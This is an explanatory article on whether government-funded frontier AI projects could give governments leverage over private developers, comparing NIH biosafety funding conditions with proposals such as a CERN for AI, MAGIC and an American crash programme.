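# Public frontier AI projects as a source of government leverage

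## How research funding came to carry safety rules

A public frontier AI project is an organisation that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and that one or more governments largely fund and control. Some people call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, and others for a new Manhattan Project, after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. One safety argument for such projects is that a government that pays for research can set rules for the people who do it, and can stop paying if they break the rules. Governments lack this leverage over frontier AI developers at present because companies and private investors provide almost all the funding. Much of the dispute about public projects is over whether public money would make AI development safer or only faster.

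A funding condition is a rule that a recipient must follow to receive or keep public money or other public support. Leverage is a government's ability to change what a developer does by granting, limiting or withdrawing something the developer needs. In biology, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used funding conditions as leverage for fifty years by attaching safety rules to its grants. Few American universities can afford to lose this money, because NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, according to its own *Request for Comment* (2026).

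### The 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result into a living cell, usually a bacterium. Some worried that an altered cell might escape from the laboratory and cause disease. Scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on safeguards for this "recombinant DNA" work. An NIH advisory committee spent a year and a half on detailed rules, and the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, announced them on 23 June 1976.

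The biochemist Maxine Singer explained the rules to California lawmakers the following January (Singer 1977, *Testimony/California State Legislature*). She pointed out that nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. The rules were meant to guard against "an unlikely, uncertain, yet unacceptable event". The guidelines therefore started out strict, and NIH would relax them only when evidence justified it. They banned six kinds of experiment, including transferring genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing any organism that carried recombinant DNA. They assigned every other experiment a level of physical containment based on its estimated hazard, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (an isolated, specially built facility). They also set levels of biological containment, which meant working with organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.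 At the middle level, no more than one in 100 million of the DNA carriers could survive in an ordinary environment.

NIH enforced these rules through the grant application. Scientists who wanted money for recombinant DNA work had to estimate the hazard, describe the containment, and certify that the right facilities and training existed. Their institution had to set up a biohazard committee to inspect the equipment. The panels of scientists who judged the proposal's merit for NIH also reviewed the safety plan.

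NIH funded research but had no general power to regulate laboratories. The original guidelines bound only the research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). An interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies to require the same of the researchers they funded, but this still left out private laboratories. In March 1977 the committee recommended legislation. Some states and cities also considered their own rules, and scientists feared a patchwork of local standards. Congress never passed the law, and the rules have since applied mainly as a condition of funding.

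### From the project to the whole institution

If a safety condition covered only NIH-funded projects, a university could comply on those projects and do riskier work with a company's money. NIH prevented this by extending the condition to the institution. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) already contained this wider rule, and a notice from NIH (2002) explained that even a privately funded project must follow the guidelines if the organisation that hosts or pays for it has any NIH grant, contract or other support for this kind of research.

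If an NIH-funded project breaks the guidelines, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for that project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. If a privately funded project breaks them, NIH can still cut off the institution's NIH grants for other recombinant DNA research. A milder penalty is to require the institution to get NIH's approval in advance for any or all recombinant DNA projects. Suppose a drug company pays a university laboratory for one gene-transfer experiment. The laboratory might be willing to give up NIH's goodwill for the contract, but the university would not let it, because other departments have dozens of NIH grants.

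A little arithmetic makes the point more general. Let *V* be the value of what the government can withhold, *p* the chance that it detects a violation and acts on it, and *C* the cost of following the rules. A recipient who cares only about money complies when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

The institution-wide rule barely changes *C* for each project but makes *V* much larger, because a single violation now puts many grants at risk. It also gives administrators a reason to watch researchers whom NIH does not fund. But a sanction this broad would hurt scientists who did nothing wrong, which probably makes NIH more reluctant to use it in full and so would lower *p*.

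Most of the checking happens inside the institution. The lead scientist first assesses the hazard. An Institutional Biosafety Committee, the successor to the biohazard committees of 1976, then makes its own assessment and approves or refuses the experiment. NIH must itself approve a few kinds of experiment. It also keeps a register of the committees, with their members' names and qualifications. Institutions must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within thirty days, and some exposures immediately, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of its current and proposed rules. Anyone may report a breach. Since June 2025, the grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* have also required committees to publish their meeting minutes. The name "guidelines" is now misleading, because following them is a condition of funding, as training slides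 such as the University of Oregon's *Responsibilities Under the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* warn staff.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its guidelines with broader rules that would cover most laboratory work with human pathogens, toxins and genetically modified cells, whether or not it involved recombinant DNA. The current guidelines bind an institution that has NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research. Under the draft, which NIH put out for comment until 19 October, *any* NIH funding would bring the institution's other biohazard research under the rules. Each institution would also need an NIH-approved written assurance before covered research could proceed, according to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the CITI Program, which provides compliance training. The draft would also ease some burdens by letting committees approve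 low-risk work without a full meeting.

### Laboratories without federal money

A company that takes no NIH money for such research is not bound by the rule, unless it works on a project that a funded institution hosts or sponsors. In the "Voluntary Compliance" section of the guidelines, NIH encourages these companies to follow the same standards and offers to protect any trade secrets they submit. Many companies may comply for reasons of their own, such as fear of lawsuits, but NIH has no grant to withdraw if they don't.

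Federal law fills only a small part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal statute on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its rules are based on legislation and apply to these agents regardless of who funds the work, so they bind private companies as well as universities.

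Two recent measures addressed private research directly. One is Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Trump ordered agencies to suspend their funding of such work and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to write a permanent policy. The office also had 180 days, until early November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" the same research where it has no federal funding. Where the government lacked the legal authority, officials were to draft a bill. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier policies had not covered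 research without federal funds.

The permanent policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Borderline projects may receive money only after a new independent body has reviewed them. The strength of the policy falls off with distance from federal money:

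- In a federally funded project, a scientist whose work may have crossed the line must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.
- A university or company that receives federal life sciences money must look for such research among its privately funded projects and report it to its main funding agency every year. The government only "strongly encourages" it to draw up plans to prevent or stop the work.
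- An institution with no federal money need not report anything. The government strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal grants or contracts.

For privately funded work at a university, the 2026 policy is weaker than the old NIH rule in one respect. NIH requires such a project to meet the same containment standards as a funded one, while the new policy mainly requires the university to disclose it. The CITI Program cautions that the funding ban is not a general ban on privately funded research. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute. Nine months after the deadline for a strategy, the footnote still left further measures on private research for an interagency working group to explore later.

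The penalties for recipients did become heavier. An institution that breaks the policy can immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A university that falsely certifies its compliance therefore risks a suit for three times the government's losses. The new review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects raise no concern. In the inequality above, these changes raise both *V* and *p* for institutions that take federal money. For a company that takes none, *V* is still close to zero, apart from whatever value the company places on future grants and contracts.

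Much of this has yet to be implemented. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that scientists had flagged as potentially dangerous stayed on hold after the policy's release, pending detailed requirements. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reported that agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish their guidance.

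The government can also influence companies indirectly, through their customers. Some firms make DNA to order, and a malicious buyer could try to order the genes of a dangerous virus. In the 2025 order, the White House told agencies that fund life sciences research to ensure that buyers of synthetic DNA use only suppliers that follow the federal framework for screening orders. A supplier with no grants of its own therefore has a commercial reason to screen, because it would otherwise lose its federally funded customers, but it can still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. In the summer of 2026, leading technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

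### Why this leverage does not reach frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier AI, and the biology rules barely apply to that work. The July 2026 policy applies when someone plans to make or modify a dangerous organism that a computer helped to design. It does not cover purely computational work, including developing models, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The U.S. Government promised only an interagency group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

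The way developers make and pay for these systems is a deeper obstacle. A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training. The program predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words, and later training rewards useful answers and successfully completed tasks. The finished weights hold nearly everything the training produced, so anyone who copies them has the model.

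Training consumes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models. People count it in specialised chips, in hours of chip time, or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the main training stage at six operations for each weight and each piece of text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion pieces of text would need about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

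which keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks. A frontier developer needs chips, electricity and skilled engineers on a scale far beyond an ordinary research grant, and it gets the money for them from investors, parent companies and customers.

Industry therefore builds most of the leading models. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, it built nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, up from about 60 percent in 2023. Universities, governments and joint projects built the rest, and governments alone built very little of that. The index's criteria for notable models include influence on other research as well as capability, so industry's share of the most capable models is probably even higher.

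NIH's rule reached widely because universities that depend on federal grants also host private research. Frontier AI has few such institutions. If the US government attached safety rules to its AI research grants and extended them to everything else the recipients did, the rules would bind many university laboratories that cannot afford to train a frontier model. A company with enough money to train one would lose little by turning the grant down.

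## The kinds of public AI project that have been proposed

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different plans. The GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested it publicly in 2017. The Simon Institute, a think tank also in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that carried the label. Some of their backers wanted a publicly funded counterweight to commercial developers. Others wanted an international institute that tests models, more computing power for European firms, or a joint project to build frontier models. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has used the comparison for a body that would coordinate AI safety research, and such a body might never train a large model.

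The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" has no agreed meaning. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, notes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that people who use it rarely mean a project as secret as the original.

Four design choices distinguish the proposals better than their labels do. The first is who pays, which may be one government, several, or governments together with companies. The second is who decides what the project builds and releases. The third is whether the project is exclusive, meaning it replaces or absorbs private frontier development, or competes with private developers. The fourth is whether it publishes its work or keeps it secret. These choices are partly independent. For example, a government can pay for a laboratory and let the scientists decide what to build. A project can also keep only some of its work secret, such as by publishing its safety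 research but not its model weights.

### CERN and the Manhattan Project themselves

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country could match American or Soviet research alone. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CAIRNE), attribute CERN's success to six features. It rests on a binding treaty between governments. It takes only public money and answers to no single country or company. Each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing council. Its funding is large and stable enough to support decades-long projects. It gathers people and machines in one place, and visiting scientists carry what they learn back to their home institutions.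 It is also open, in that its founding convention bars military work and requires it to make its results public.

The US Army directed the Manhattan Project from 1942 for a single military purpose, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. At its peak the project had about 130,000 workers, most of whom knew only their own part of the job. Government contractors, rather than the Army, staffed the main sites. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. Most American national laboratories are still contractor-operated, meaning that the government owns and funds them while a university or company manages them.

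Neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project had to overtake or absorb an existing industry. CERN has few rivals because colliding particles isn't profitable, and there was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942. Brundage sees this as a real difference from AI, which began in companies and so has different interests and habits. The founders of a public AI project would have to decide what to do about private developers that are already ahead.

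### Laboratories that would compete with companies

A laboratory that competes with private developers is the easier kind to set up, because nobody has to shut anything down. The most detailed plan for one is *Building CERN for AI*, which Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. It followed a call for a CERN for AI by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The plan proposes an institution that would help Europe's economy and security from its first day and could one day build some of the most advanced AI systems in the world. Its mission would be "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society.

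The research would have two tracks. Programme directors with wide freedom would pay universities and companies across Europe to work on a hard problem for five to seven years, following the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In-house teams would do work that needs secrecy or long collaboration, such as cybersecurity and training large models. At least a quarter of the computing power and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable, because CFG feared that the money would otherwise go to quick commercial wins.

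Member countries would control the project through a board of their political representatives, which would set strategy and approve the safety rules, while managers would run daily affairs. Two independent expert boards would advise the political board, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on the training and release of larger models. Companies could advise but would have no executive role. The founding members would be the EU countries, the other countries in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later entrants could become partial members, with no vote and no access to the most sensitive models. A member that passed on technology without permission could be expelled. Most of the initial €30–35 billion would come from the EU, national governments and business partners.

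Under CFG's plan, the institution would be open by default and restrict access in stages as its models became more dangerous. It would start by publishing its model weights. If a model were too risky to publish, vetted companies could license the weights, and the institution would run the most dangerous models only on its own servers. CFG also wants to decide in advance which capabilities would trigger tighter security or additional oversight, so that nobody has to invent the rules in a crisis. These rules would apply only to the institution's own models.

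Hoos and Irgens want a single European research centre under a treaty, with no private money, which would be closer to the original CERN. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, has campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018. Hoos and Irgens's article draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from CESAER, an association of technical universities. By then the Commission had compared its own plans, including a series of large supercomputing centres and a set of research grants, to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of taking a popular name and changing its meaning.

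The two European plans disagree on points that affect who would control the laboratory. CFG rejected a treaty because negotiating one takes years. It preferred a Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership under EU law, and pointed out that the EU had one for supercomputers running ten months after it was proposed. But Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success partly to its independence from industry and from the Commission, and a Joint Undertaking would probably be less independent of both. They also admire CERN's practice of pairing each political delegate with a scientist, whereas CFG would fill the board with political representatives alone. CFG argues that AI is already so political that a neutral-looking board would only invite behind-the-scenes influence.

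Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) model their proposal in *Airbus for AI* on the European aircraft manufacturer. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, created Airbus because no European aircraft maker could compete alone with the large American manufacturers. The Public AI network, which promotes the plan, presents it in a summary, *An Airbus for AI* (2025), as a way for countries other than the United States and China to reach the frontier together.

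The members of a proposed "Public AI Company" might include Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain. Each country would nominate a "national entity", which could be a private firm such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The company would coordinate the expensive first stage of training, share computing power and sell access through a single service. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines buy and fly Airbus planes. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan describe the base models as free and open-source, although the original brief cautioned that open source is not a business model.

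Governments could buy shares in the company, commit public services to using its models, or give it access to public data. Governments would have limited control over its products, because Tan and colleagues want managers to follow customers' needs and ignore political favour. They suggest starting with four laboratories instead of twenty and leave the legal form open. It could be a merger, a cooperative or a loose federation.

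Tan and colleagues are sceptical of a CERN for AI. They group it with research consortia, which they think have the wrong incentives to make products, and they point to several publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. But private developers can also struggle to attract users. Tan and colleagues themselves report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the French market in July 2025, while ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the consumer market worldwide. They also quote Sam Altman, who said in 2021 that OpenAI had sought public funding before turning to investors but found no interest.

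*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case to "bridge powers", its name for capable countries outside the two AI superpowers. The signatories include Hoos and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a joint project would let members keep their sovereignty and give them more influence over global rules, and it cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

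### One project in place of many

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international treaty that would give one laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could escape human control. They also fear that its abilities could become dangerous during training, before anyone has a finished model to inspect.

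Member states would order cloud companies, which rent computing power to most developers, to refuse any training run above a limit. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A model with 100 billion weights can need about six times as much, so a ban at that level would now stop a good deal of ordinary commercial development. Members would lower the limit as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power. They would also track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that did not join.

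The laboratory's researchers would first try to build models that matched existing ones and were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly extend the models' abilities; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate compartments at an isolated site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking. In principle, any country could join and share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) restates the plan and also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

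Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many groups with different ideas, and that a project open to every country would be harder to guard. To address the security problem, they propose letting many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. They do not try to show that the moratorium is politically feasible.

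MAGIC's power over private developers would come from the ban. Governments that could enforce it would control frontier development even without the laboratory. The laboratory would give countries a reason to accept the ban, because members would receive the scientific results and a share of the economic gains. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes separate institutions to regulate AI and to build frontier models. Countries could accumulate large amounts of compute only if they signed verifiable safety commitments, which an international agency would monitor. A CERN for AI would train the frontier models in one facility and share them under the agency's supervision.

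Brundage proposes moving to a single leading project gradually and by agreement. A small group of companies and countries would begin by developing highly secure chips and data centres. They would then pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine computing power and technical secrets to build systems well beyond human intelligence only after these steps. In the last stage, they would spread the benefits around the world, often through weaker versions of the models. Brundage puts security and safety first because a coalition that pooled its best technology at the start would probably have it stolen, and would have no plan for handling it safely.

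To start the project, one company might commit 1 percent of its computing power. A second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on. Participants could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed, so that no company has to commit alone. Brundage sees two practical benefits. The project could bring together the best security and safety engineers, who now work for rival companies and each help only one. A project with a large lead could also slow down when safety required it, since a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. He leaves open whether competing with the project would eventually become illegal.

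It is hard to concentrate the technology without concentrating power over it. Brundage suggests that the largest decisions should need consent from a wide range of parties, and that the public should have a say on acceptable risk. Ordinary people chosen by lottery might make some decisions, partly to stop a member with a secret rival project from using its vote to stall the others. The project would protect its weights and some algorithms but would otherwise be open to outside scrutiny. The United States would ideally lead, allies in the chip supply chain would join early, and China could not stay outside for long.

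Brundage compares his plan with the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He thinks AI may be easier to control in one respect, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine essential for producing the best chips. He has no settled answer on military uses and does not work out how companies would profit from what they contributed. These are large gaps, since profit and military strength are the main reasons companies and governments would want to keep their projects separate.

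Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), also describes a gradual merger, but among American allies. His US-led public-private partnership would start with a pilot project and increase investment based on the results. It would then absorb the remaining projects and finally reach agreements with adversaries.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the developers that a merger of this kind would have to include. At Davos in January 2026 he said that he sometimes talks about an international equivalent of CERN for AI, which would take a rigorous scientific approach to the final steps towards AGI. He was open to a pause in development if everyone took part. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and he called international cooperation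 "a little bit tricky at the moment". He proposed no funding plan or governing structure. His support commits Google to little while that condition is so far from being met, but it shows that the head of a leading developer is sympathetic to the idea.

### An American crash programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would refuse to leave such a powerful technology to start-ups once they understood it. He expected the leading developers to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those between the Pentagon and its contractors, rather than be literally nationalised. Their core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for vast amounts of computing power and electricity.

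Aschenbrenner both predicted the project and argued for it. He wanted the United States and its allies to build superhuman AI before China, and he doubted that a start-up could keep its model weights from Chinese spies. He also preferred to have a decisive weapon controlled by an established chain of command, under elected leaders and the courts, than privately by the head of a company. His project would therefore give the government a great deal of control over developers, much of which it would use to win the race against China.

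In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Under its proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies top priority under the rules for military procurement. Existing companies would do the work, rather than a government laboratory like Los Alamos, and the commissioners attached no safety conditions to the money.

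As of December 2026, neither project exists. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since its date has not arrived, but the leading American developers remain private companies that raise their own money. Congress has not created the commission's programme. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House relied on private companies and promised them lighter regulation. The closest project in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It applies AI to scientific research through the Energy Department's laboratories and leaves frontier development to the companies.

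### Control or independence

The main proposals fall into place as follows.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Exclusive or competing | Open or secret | Chief aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | EU, member countries, some companies | Board of member countries | Competing | Open, except for sensitive work | Competitiveness, independence and trustworthy AI |
| Hoos and Irgens | Member countries | Scientific and political delegates, as at CERN | Competing | Unspecified; CERN itself is open | Independence |
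| Airbus for AI (Tan and colleagues) | Governments and investors | Company managers and national entities | Competing | Mostly open models | Independence and competitiveness |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Member countries | Member countries, under a treaty | Exclusive by law | Secret | Control |
| Brundage | Companies and governments | Many parties, with public input | Increasingly exclusive | Open to scrutiny, with secret weights | Control and shared benefits |
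| Hassabis | Unspecified | Unspecified | A joint effort for the final steps | Unspecified | Safety |
| Aschenbrenner | US government and companies | US government | Absorbs the leading developers | Secret | Control and a lead over China |
| US-China commission | US government | US government, through contracts | Pays existing companies | Unspecified | A lead over China |

The exclusive projects aim to control the companies that build frontier AI. The competing projects aim mainly to strengthen domestic industry and gain independence from foreign suppliers, and they would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google free to carry on as before.

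CFG does hope to influence those companies indirectly, by setting an example with its safety rules and starting a "race to the top". It argues that Europe will struggle to shape an AI industry that lies mostly outside its borders. CFG's influence would depend largely on whether the European models were good enough to take customers from American ones. Unless a law requires it, a company has little reason to copy the safety practices of a laboratory with weaker models.

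Supporters of independence disagree about how capable their models must be. Tan and colleagues would begin with existing open models and build up demand before spending billions on a frontier model. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country that wants real sovereignty has to compete at the frontier, and he dismisses anything less as "sovereignty theatre". If he is right, a government that wants independence must keep pace with the leading companies, which would leave little room for the slow, cautious development that Hausenloy and Brundage hope to get from a single project.

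## How a public project would give a government leverage

A government that built a public frontier AI laboratory would gain leverage over private developers only if those developers had something to lose by refusing its rules. A developer offered funding with conditions will compare the offer with what it could do without the money.

Let *S* be the value to a developer of the work it can do with public support, and *A* the value of the work it could do with its best alternative, after paying for that alternative. Let *C* be the cost of following the government's rules. A developer that cares only about money accepts the rules when

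*S* − *A* > *C*.

A developer that loses public support falls back on its alternative, so the government can take away only the difference, *S* − *A*. This difference corresponds to *V* for NIH grants.

Whether a developer accepts a government's rules depends on its circumstances, as an example with invented numbers shows. A university research group could use time on a public supercomputer to do work worth $5 million to it. If it refused the rules for using the machine, a cloud company would donate enough computing power for $1 million worth of research. Refusing would therefore lose the group $4 million, while following the rules would cost it $500,000 in staff time, so it accepts.

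A start-up could use public compute to train a model worth $300 million to its founders. Investors would pay for the same compute in return for shares worth $140 million, leaving the founders with $160 million. The government's rules for using public compute would delay the launch and cost the founders $100 million. The start-up would accept the rules because they cost less than the shares it would otherwise give up. If investors became keener and settled for shares worth $80 million, the rules would cost more than the shares, and the start-up would turn down the public compute.

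A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue might be offered $1 billion of free compute a year if it follows certain rules. The compute would let it do work worth $3 billion, but the offer is worth only $1 billion to it because it could buy the same compute itself for that price. The rules would apply to all its frontier work and delay each new model by some weeks. If the delays cost it 5 percent of its revenue, or $2.5 billion, it would refuse the offer.

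| Developer | *S* | *A* | *S* − *A* | *C* | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Start-up | $300 million | $160 million | $140 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Large company | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | No |

The large company has a good alternative, and it also loses more from the rules because they slow down a much bigger business. As it grows, *C* rises but the government's compute becomes no more valuable to it, so a subsidy of fixed size gives the government less leverage over time.

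A developer may also take the money and break the rules. As with NIH grants, compliance then also depends on the chance *p* of being caught and penalised, and the developer obeys only when *p* × (*S* − *A*) > *C*. The start-up would save $100 million by cheating and lose $140 million if penalised, so the chance of being caught and penalised would have to be more than about 71 percent.

Real developers care about lawsuits, their reputation and what their own researchers think, as well as money, and some would follow many of the rules anyway. *C* is low for those developers, so they accept readily, but the rules change little about what they do. A government most needs leverage over developers that find safety expensive, and those developers are the most likely to refuse.

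### Rules for the project's own work

A government doesn't have to bargain with a laboratory it owns. It can write safety rules into the founding law, appoint the managers, and withhold money for a training run until the laboratory has finished its tests. This works if officials understand what the laboratory is doing and will accept a delay when a test goes badly. They may find a delay hard to accept if the government founded the laboratory to catch up with a rival.

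Even excellent rules would cover only the public laboratory. Suppose that five private developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6 percent. If a public laboratory with a 0.5 percent chance of an accident joins them, the total rises to about 10.1 percent, because the laboratory adds some risk and the other five developers have not changed. If the laboratory replaced one of the five instead, the total would fall to about 8.2 percent, and most of the remaining risk would still come from the companies. A competing project reduces the overall risk only if it takes work away from less careful developers or changes how they behave.

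A large technical lead would give the laboratory some time to be careful, though Brundage accepts that outsiders would limit how long it could wait. He also suspects that some abilities, perhaps including the design of new biological weapons, would be dangerous in anyone's hands, however much better the leader's models are. A private developer that reached that level a year after the public laboratory would still create the danger. Brundage replies that having more computing power than others will always be some advantage, and that the leader could still use its models to help protect society.

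Many competing projects would have no lead. Chatham House thinks that a CERN for AI devoted to safety research and public goods would probably not control the most capable systems. Its researchers would have to ask companies how those systems work, and the companies would want to keep much of that secret. Even if a company published the safety problems it found, outsiders would learn of them late. A public laboratory could not impose on its competitors the kind of legal duty to share safety information that aerospace companies have.

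### An exclusive project

An exclusive project deals with the coverage problem by leaving developers nowhere else to do frontier work, so *A* in the inequality falls towards zero. The company with $50 billion in revenue refused free compute because it could buy the same compute elsewhere. If it couldn't, refusing would cost it the full $3 billion. Following the rules would cost $2.5 billion, so it would accept. In practice it would have far more at stake, since it could lose its whole frontier business.

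Governments could outlaw the training of frontier models outside the public project. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a worldwide ban on large training runs. They suggest that it might have two limits, a lower "Frontier Threshold" and a higher "Horizon Threshold", and that developers might have to disclose large training runs to international auditors. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 analysis, describes how a government project might get a similar result without a formal ban, by monopolising the necessary computing power so that nobody else could train a frontier model.

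Some writers treat exclusivity as close to a requirement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a successful national AI project would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block those of adversaries. It leaves open which legal powers the US government could use to bring in other developers.

An exclusive project works only if governments can find and stop unauthorised training. This is easier while training a frontier model requires a large data centre full of specialised chips. Hausenloy and colleagues expect more people to gain access to that much computing power as investment grows and chips become better and cheaper. The ban would also have to work abroad, because a developer that could move to a country outside the agreement would again have an alternative to the public project.

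The global project in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explicitly depends on such a ban. Countries would first agree to restrict frontier AI, and the paper assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under those restrictions. The restrictions would provide the coverage, while the project would let its members spend more on safety without fear that a competitor would overtake them. The paper concedes that the project might require unprecedented coordination between states and could become powerful compared with any single state.

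Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and has no exception for safety, so Brundage suspects that governments would have to give companies special permission to merge their work voluntarily.

Exclusivity also makes it harder to credibly threaten to withdraw funding. NIH can stop one university's grant and fund similar research at another. A government with only one AI project would end its own programme if it stopped paying, perhaps while foreign rivals carried on. The contractors running the project would know this. To discipline them, the government would have to find other people who could do the job, so the contractors would have leverage over the government too. Officials could also use their own new power for purposes unrelated to safety.

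### Access in return for wider rules

A government with a competing project could influence private developers by offering its compute, models or data to any that agreed to follow the project's safety rules in all their frontier work, including work they funded themselves. NIH's institution-wide rule is the closest precedent.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki suggest that companies and countries taking part in a European project should receive research, data sets and dividends from its commercial models. They describe these benefits as a fair return, but a government could use them as leverage by making them conditional on companies following safety rules in their own work.

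The condition would apply to the leading developers only if they wanted something they could not get elsewhere. Reddel and Pataki estimated that a European project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. To attract those companies by offering compute, the project would need spare capacity beyond that. The large company in the example would want public support worth over $2.5 billion a year more than its alternative. Governments might do better to offer things that money can't easily buy, such as classified information about cyberattacks, but they could offer those without building a laboratory.

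The government would also have to be able to cut off a developer that broke the rules. Openness conflicts with this, because a company can forever keep its copy of any model weights the project has published. The Centre for Future Generations' institution would start by publishing its weights, so it could later withhold only its compute, its unpublished research and any restricted models.

Companies might have other reasons to join. Brundage suggests that some would hope to sell chips, energy or construction to the project, or would enjoy the prestige of leading it. Others might see joining as protection against nationalisation, or against regulation harsh enough to destroy their business, but only if they found the government's threat credible.

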